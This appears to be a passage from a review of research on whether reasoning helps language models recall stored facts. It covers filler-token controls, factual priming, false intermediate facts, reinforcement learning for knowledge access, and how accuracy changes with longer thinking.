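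On SimpleQA Verified, performance improved with up to about 2,000 tokens of filler and began to decline at about 4,000. No amount of filler matched real thinking on the researchers' overall measure, which gives more weight to large values of $k$. For a single attempt, however, filler appears to provide most of the gain that real thinking does. With real thinking, the model's accuracy was 27.9% and 56.9% on slightly smaller versions of the two question sets.

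Filler had not helped Allen-Zhu and Li's small models. Models trained to think may have learned to use the extra tokens for computation.

### Related facts as cues

In its thinking on these questions, the model rarely made a chain of deductions. More often, it listed possible answers, recalled related facts or described a search it might run. Gekhman and colleagues suspected that the related facts themselves helped the model recall the answer. They call this effect factual priming, after the way one concept makes related ones easier for people to recall.

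To test this, they had Gemini 2.5 Pro extract the facts from each piece of thinking. They then removed the following:

- facts that only repeated the question
- any statement that linked the correct answer to the question
- any statement that linked the model's own final answer to the question, if that was different

Gemini 2.5 Flash received the remaining list of facts either as extra context with thinking off or in place of its thinking. Each version had a control with filler of the same length. The facts worked clearly better than the filler in both versions, and they recovered most of the gain from thinking even when thinking was off. On EntityQuestions, replacing the thinking with the list worked as well as full thinking and used far fewer tokens.

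The filter kept facts about other things that mentioned the answer, and these could still serve as hints. A stricter filter removed every fact that mentioned the answer. The gain was then smaller but still well above the gain from filler, so copying the answer's name cannot explain the whole effect. However, the remaining facts still depend on the thinking that produced them, so if the model had almost found the answer, they may be unusually closely related to it.

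When asked for the tenth king of Nepal with thinking off, Gemini answered Jitari Malla. With thinking on, it listed the kings in order and correctly answered Birendra. The researchers then deleted the statement that Birendra was the tenth king. With thinking off, the model still answered Birendra when given the remaining facts, but it named the seventh king when given filler of the same length. This example resembles the one about pi, because the training text probably contains a list of the kings, and naming the first nine leads to the tenth. The list also rules out nine wrong answers, which makes it hard to separate recall from inference.

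### False facts along the way

The cues a model writes for itself can be false. One of UL2's recitations in the earlier study correctly credited the uncertainty principle to Heisenberg but dated his paper to 1935, eight years too late. That error did no harm, but a false fact about the subject of a question could lead to a wrong answer.

Gekhman and colleagues checked this by having a model with web search verify every fact in every piece of Gemini 2.5 Flash's thinking. They excluded thinking with no facts or with facts the checker could not verify. On SimpleQA Verified, the final answer was correct 41.4% of the time when all the facts were true and 26.4% when at least one was false. On EntityQuestions, the figures were 71.1% and 32.2%.

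Much of that difference could arise because models state more false facts and give more wrong answers when a subject is obscure. The researchers therefore compared attempts that contained false facts with other attempts at the same question, using only questions with at least ten of each. Attempts with false facts were still less likely to be correct, but the difference was much smaller. The researchers conclude that false intermediate facts encourage false answers. But they did not test this by inserting false facts, so some other flaw in an attempt might have caused both the false fact and the wrong answer.

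They also simulated a system that keeps only the more promising attempts.

| Attempts kept | SimpleQA Verified | EntityQuestions |
|---|---|---|
| All | 27.9% | 56.9% |
| Those that recall facts | 30.2% | 58.4% |
| Those whose facts are all correct | 31.3% | 59.8% |

The last method needs a search engine to check the facts, but a system with a search engine could look up the answer instead. The method is more likely to be used in training, where developers could reward models for recalling true facts in their reasoning.

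### Training models to think their way to a fact

Developers train models to reason mainly on mathematics and programming problems, which may not teach them to reason in ways that help them recall facts. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (Ma and Hewitt, 2026) provides weak evidence for this. Adding "think step-by-step" to the prompt raised GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy on factual questions by about a point but did not help it with mathematics, where it presumably already reasoned as well as it could.

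They then trained the model on TriviaQA with reinforcement learning. For each question, it thought and answered eight times. An answer earned 1 point if it matched a reference answer exactly and 0.5 if it merely contained one, with a small penalty for the wrong format. Training compared each attempt's reward $r_k$ with the average of its group:

$$A_k = r_k - \frac{1}{8}\sum_{j=1}^{8} r_j.$$

Training made the tokens of an attempt more likely when $A_k$ was positive and less likely when it was negative. The reward did not specify what the thinking should contain. For comparison, a second copy of the model was fine-tuned on correct attempts collected before training began.

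| Test | Before | Fine-tuned on its own correct attempts | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 60.1% | 63.8% | 70.0% |
| Natural Questions | 30.7% | 31.5% | 34.9% |
| HotpotQA (multi-hop) | 25.5% | 26.0% | 27.6% |
| SimpleQA | 3.5% | 4.0% | 4.1% |

The gain on SimpleQA was too small to be statistically significant. On TriviaQA, exact matches rose from 36.5% to 63.6%, a much larger increase than the table shows, but much of that increase probably came from the model learning to give answers in the expected form.

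Training hardly changed the model's thinking. Its average length on TriviaQA grew from 94 tokens to 107, and Ma and Hewitt saw no consistent improvement in its quality. When asked who wrote "Plain Tales from the Hills", the original model brought up Rabindranath Tagore and then settled on an invented Pakistani writer, while the trained model immediately wrote "Rudyard Kipling". In another case, the trained model went back and forth between Mexico, Venezuela, Vietnam and Colombia as the location of a dam before correctly choosing Mexico. Ma and Hewitt acknowledge that the trained model sometimes seems to just guess more accurately after a little thinking.

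Their experiment cannot show whether the model learned to think better or to recall better. *Beyond Reasoning* used similar rewards but did not let the models think at all, and removed test questions about any fact that appeared in training.

| Model | TriviaQA, before and after | Natural Questions, before and after | SimpleQA, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63.5%, 69.9% | 30.2%, 46.4% | 5.4%, 4.7% |
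| OLMo-2 7B | 54.9%, 65.9% | 22.8%, 36.9% | 3.6%, 4.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 49.4%, 59.9% | 21.4%, 34.1% | 4.2%, 3.9% |

On TriviaQA and Natural Questions, these gains were larger than those from prompting the original models to reason, and taking a vote over 32 direct answers barely helped. So reinforcement learning can improve recall even when the model writes nothing before its answer, and Ma and Hewitt's results need not all come from better reasoning.

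Among questions the models originally got wrong, the training corrected about half of those whose right answer had appeared in 9 to 16 of 128 earlier attempts, but only 6–13% of those whose right answer had never appeared. The models may still have been able to produce even these answers, since an unlikely answer can fail to appear in 128 attempts by chance. With 256 attempts per question, the models without this training did nearly as well as the trained ones.

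Questions that the model failed in all 128 attempts were also the most useful for training. Training only on these gave 83% of the full gain, compared with 31% for an equal number of questions that the model usually got right. The model produced a few correct answers during training, and the rewards made them more common.

Zhang, Kaniselvan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Improves Traversal of Parametric Knowledge in LLMs*, separated the training facts from the test facts more strictly. They trained Qwen3-8B on facts whose subject and answer never appeared together in a large collection of web text. They tested it on facts that appeared there often but that the model had failed to give in three attempts. The two sets covered different relations, so if birthplaces were in the training set, for example, they were not in the test set. Reinforcement learning raised accuracy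 on the test facts from 0% to 10.1%, while ordinary fine-tuning on the same data raised it to 1.0%. The low score for fine-tuning suggests that the gain from reinforcement learning did not come simply from giving the model a fourth attempt.

Most of the gain depended on training with new attempts from the model as it improved. Fine-tuning on one fixed set of its own correct answers gave 2.4%, while collecting new ones throughout training gave 9.6%, about the same as reinforcement learning. In *Beyond Reasoning*, however, fine-tuning on newly collected correct answers was clearly worse than reinforcement learning, so it remains unclear how much penalizing wrong answers helps.

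Other methods reward a model for writing useful facts before answering. In *From Storage to Access*, Ying, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave a model a question and up to ten retrieved facts, none of which contained the answer. They trained it to add linking facts and rewarded it when a second model, whose weights stayed fixed, could then answer correctly. With Qwen2.5-7B, average accuracy on three multi-hop tests rose from 24.4% to 31.3%, compared with 28.2% for recitation. But the added facts may include the answer itself, in which case the second model only has to copy it. *SSRL* (2025) trains a model to write search queries and answer them from its own weights.

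### Recall, inference or more varied guesses

These results have at least three possible explanations. Writing related text first might help a model recall a stored fact, let it infer a fact it never stored, or make its answers more varied, so that one of them is right by luck.

Thinking could raise pass@k just by making a model's guesses more varied. Suppose a model names the same wrong author 100 times without thinking, but names 50 different authors with thinking. Its chance of including the right one goes up even if it knows nothing more. Gekhman and colleagues chose relations with many possible answers, which makes lucky guesses rare, though a question may still have only a few plausible answers. Single-attempt accuracy also rose, which is better evidence against this explanation because random variety would not favor the right answer.

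Inference is harder to exclude. The filler experiment rules out inference from written facts, since the text contained none, but the model could still have inferred something in its hidden states. Inference is harder still to exclude for the lists of recalled facts and for the medical codes that Zhang and colleagues tested. DeepSeek-V3's multiple-choice accuracy on the codes rose from 54% to 72% when it was prompted to go through the classification level by level. The researchers take this as a sign that the model had stored the codes' meanings. But a model that had stored only which part of the body a group of codes covers could also rule out some options.

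Better recall is the most natural explanation for the gains on facts that models demonstrably store. On WikiProfile, thinking helped far more with encoded facts than with unencoded ones. Better recall also fits the finding that reinforcement learning without thinking improved answers about facts absent from training. A cleaner test would teach a model invented facts about people like Tolvik, which it could not infer from related knowledge, and compare its answers with thinking, with filler, and with neither.

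### What longer thinking costs

Thinking takes time and computing power, and its benefits level off. Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025), in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, had 14 models from 2025 think for different lengths of time before answering factual questions. For most of the models, more thinking did not consistently improve accuracy. OpenAI's o4-mini, for example, wrote more than eight times as many thinking tokens with almost no change in accuracy. The study compared shorter thinking with longer thinking, so its results are consistent with the gains from turning thinking on.

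Longer thinking often produced more false answers. Most of the models had instructions to say "I don't know" unless they were sure. When GPT-OSS-20B thought for longer, the share of SimpleQA questions it answered wrongly rose by 25 percentage points. In 95% of the new errors, it had declined to answer after shorter thinking. In one case, it first suggested that a researcher had received an honor "maybe in 2005", then invented supporting details until it was fairly sure of the wrong year.

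Zhao and colleagues interpret this as confirmation bias. As further evidence, they report that the wrong answer first appeared 46% of the way through GPT-OSS-20B's thinking at low effort but 17% of the way through at high effort. This is weaker evidence than the invented details, because the high-effort thinking was more than eight times as long, so the wrong answer appeared after more tokens than at low effort.

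They also give a mathematical argument that thinking cannot help with arbitrary facts, such as a stranger's birthday, because it only processes information already in the prompt and the weights. This limit applies to facts that the model never stored. Thinking may still help with facts that the weights contain but the model cannot retrieve directly.

Even with thinking, models could not recall some of those facts on WikiProfile, especially rare ones. Reinforcement learning also helped little on the obscure questions in SimpleQA, where the small models tested rarely produced a correct answer to reward.
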